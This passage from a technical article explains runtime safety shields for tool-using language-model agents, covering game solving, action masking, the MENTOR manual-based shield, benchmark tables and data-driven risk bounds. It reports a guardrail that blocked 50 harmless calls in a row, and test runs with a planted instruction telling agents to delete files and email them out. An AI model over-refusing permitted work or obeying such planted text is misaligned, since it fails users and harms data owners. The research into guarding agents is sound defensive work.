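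ToolDec's removal of dead-end states also works backwards, but there a state survives if a single path from it ends legally.

The graph has to cover all the accounts together. With k = 3, the agent can always release one account in time, with one call to spare. If it uses that call to place a hold on a second account, it has two calls left to release the first account and three to release the second. In the worst case, the first account needs both of the next two calls, which leaves one call to release the second, and that call may fail. Separate shields for the two accounts would allow the second hold, but a joint shield blocks it until the agent has released the first account.

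### The cost of computing a shield

Once the graph exists, solving the game takes time proportional to the graph's size, because the computation handles each possible result of a call at most once. When it removes a state, it also removes every call that might lead there. If that leaves another state with no calls, it removes that state too.

The graph can be huge because it combines a model of the tools with automata for the rules, and for rules in temporal logic those automata can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. De Giacomo and Vardi showed in 2015 that deciding whether the agent can always win is 2EXPTIME-complete for general formulas on finite traces, so doubly exponential time is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Baier, Camacho and colleagues claimed in *Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete* (2016) that single exponential time is enough, but later work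 has kept the doubly exponential bound. Checking whether a formula has any legal run needs only polynomial memory, so guarding against every possible tool result is provably harder.

These are worst cases, but many practical rules need few states. The hold rule with k = 2 needs only the four states in the table, plus one for a violation.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues' main example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds one or two litres a second, users draw off up to one litre a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks any attempt to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres would break no rule at that moment, but three seconds of inflow could add six litres and fill the tank.

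They tested shields on this tank, on robots in small grid worlds, on a simulated car and on the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shielded learners broke none of the safety rules, and in most cases they also learned faster, though in *Seaquest* the shield made no difference to performance. The shields for the robots, car and tank took at most two seconds to compute, but these were small problems with simple rules.

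A shield can work in two ways. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner propose an action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The learner can also propose a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

The second design matters for rules that make a call compulsory. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that a gate that only refuses calls can't enforce these rules. After a hold with k = 2, such a gate refuses everything except a release, but the model may never propose one, and the account stays frozen. A post-posed shield would make the release call itself. This is easy here because the shield tracks which account is on hold. It would be harder if the missing call needed arguments that only the model could supply.

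### Masking without look-ahead

In reinforcement learning for games, many designers use a simpler method called invalid-action masking, which works like token masking but removes whole actions that are invalid in the current state. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compares this method with giving the agent a negative reward when it tries an invalid action.

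Training with a mask still produces a valid policy gradient, which is the gradient of the expected reward. In experiments, masking continued to work well as the number of invalid actions grew, while agents penalised for invalid actions sometimes struggled to find even their first reward. Agents trained with a mask still behaved usefully after it was removed.

Such a mask doesn't look ahead. Placing a hold is valid, so the mask permits it even when k = 1. But a designer can use the same training software with a shield by masking every action that might leave the winning region. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with MaskablePPO, a standard learning algorithm that accepts masks. In one test world, the agent crosses slippery ground near lava, and the user can set a threshold for the shield. In another, an adversary tries to catch the agent, and the shield guards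 against the worst moves the adversary could make.

### A shield built from a company manual

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield for language-model agents from a written manual. In its example, a manual for business travel, the agent must check the distance before booking anything, may not book flights of less than 500 km, and may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago without giving a reason.

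Before any run, language models translate the manual into temporal-logic formulas and conditions on arguments, and compare the result with sample runs. The software then turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment, and marks which calls in each state are unsafe and which make progress on an outstanding duty. The same shield works for every task the manual covers.

If the agent tries to book a train first, MENTOR blocks the call, returns the rule and suggests the distance check. The check gives 700 km, so a flight is legal. When the agent requests business class, MENTOR blocks that call too, and a logic solver finds the permitted value, "economy". MENTOR also prevents the agent from finishing until a booking has succeeded. For models with open weights, it can mask the tokens of unsafe calls and raise the probability of useful ones.

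The table shows results on MANTRA, a benchmark from the same group. A task counts as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five runs.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini: no shield | With shield | Claude Haiku 4.5: no shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (47) | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (43) | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| τ²-retail (57) | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| τ²-airline (44) | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

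The standard errors are five to eight points, so chance could explain the smaller gains. Weak models improved much more. On the bank tasks in AgentOrca, another benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0% to 76% and Qwen3-8B from 37% to 80%.

Much of the benefit probably comes from the advice. In one airline task, the competing guardrail DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless look-ups, because it wrongly required the customer's confirmation. The agent kept repeating the blocked calls and never booked anything.

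MENTOR doesn't strictly enforce every duty, though. On MANTRA, it lets the agent finish after 25 calls even if a duty is still open. The paper also defines a call as safe if some compliant complete run still exists after it, and by that definition the hold would be safe even with k = 1. The strict game would be impossible to win in the travel example, because an airline could reject every booking.

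The shield can also receive wrong information about tool results. Many tools return ordinary text, so a second language model, the labeller, translates each result into a fixed label such as "at least 500 km". With labels from GPT-4.1, Qwen3-8B succeeded in all three runs on 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks. With labels from five open models without special training, the figure was between 2% and 7%, far below what the same agent achieved without a shield. Using a small model fine-tuned for labelling raised it to 68%.

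### What refusals cost

Each refusal requires another query to the model. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, prove that the shield that forbids the fewest calls can be arbitrarily more disruptive than a stricter one. In their example, an agent must test and scan a new version of a program, in either order, before deploying it. Suppose the agent tends to request deployment after testing but before scanning. If it tests first, the shield may have to refuse several requests before the agent runs the scan. If the shield requires the scan first, the agent requests deployment only when that is legal. For this agent, the stricter order is better if the probability of an early request is above 43/60, or about 72%.

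The same example shows that solving the game can reveal a flaw in the workflow. An incident may freeze all releases after deployment has started. If the software then goes live without another tool call, the shield can't stop it, so the only safe choice is never to start deploying. Gu and Zhu split the deployment into two phases so that the shield can block a later call.

### When tools don't behave as the model predicts

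A shield's guarantee depends on its model of how the tools behave. If the release tool fails twice in a row, a hold with k = 2 breaks the rule even though the shield worked as designed. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable when which actions are safe depends on the state of the environment. Their construction treats the game as won once the environment does something the model excludes, so the shield guarantees nothing after that point.

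A designer can make the model more conservative by adding possible results. This never makes the shield less safe, but it may forbid useful calls. For example, allowing for unlimited failures rules out every hold. One result worth adding is "unknown", because a refund request that times out may still have gone through, and an agent that treats it as failed and tries again may pay twice. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) distinguishes whether a call was permitted, whether it took effect, and whether the caller has acceptable evidence of that. It recommends keeping the same operation key when the agent retries, which can help the payment system detect the repeated request.

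Another remedy is a fallback call that always works. If the agent can hand a frozen account to an employee who is certain to release it in time, the shield can permit a hold even with k = 1, as long as the handover is the next call. Halting the agent wouldn't be enough, because the account would stay frozen.

A designer can also learn how tools behave from records and accept a small, known risk. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, describe each state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has received confirmation. For each state and call, they compute a set C(s, a) of result probabilities that are compatible with the records. The risk of harm within the next t calls is then at most

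Vₜ(s) = max over permitted a, and over q in C(s, a), of Σ q(s′) × Vₜ₋₁(s′),

where V is 1 in a harmful state and 0 once the agent has safely halted. The first maximum covers every agent that obeys the shield, so a company can replace the language model without recomputing the bound. The second covers the uncertainty in the records.

For example, if a company records 10,000 releases, each attempted with one call left, and 100 of them fail, Baheri and Wei's formula gives an upper limit of 2.4% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. With 40,000 releases and the same share of failures, the limit falls to 1.7%, so a company that accepts a 2% risk for each run with a single hold could permit holds even with k = 1. The company has to fix the sample size before looking at the records.

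If the records contain too few examples of a call, the method assumes that the call will have the worst of its listed results. Baheri and Wei tested this in a simulated file system, using records of 4,000 runs by a careful scripted agent that never did harm. A shield that treated unseen results as impossible forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent then did harm in every trial. Their shield forbade 4.2% of the combinations of state and call and prevented all the harm.

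They then put the same shield in front of the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 models. Some of the runs contained a planted instruction to delete files and email them out. None of the 1,050 shielded runs ended in harm. Without the shield, the largest model did harm in 20.7% of its runs at temperature zero. Its success rate was 55.3% with or without the shield. The models are old, and Baheri and Wei designed the test environment themselves, so the results are only modest evidence about how the method would work in a company's systems.

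The bound still depends on human judgement. An engineer has to list every possible result of each call, and the guarantee fails if one is missing. The chosen facts must also capture everything in the past that affects the next result. If releases usually fail because the bank's server is down, one failure makes another more likely, and a model without a fact about the server will underestimate the risk. Baheri and Wei check for such gaps by testing whether earlier states help to predict the next result, though passing this test doesn't prove that a model is right. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of the seven combinations with enough data.
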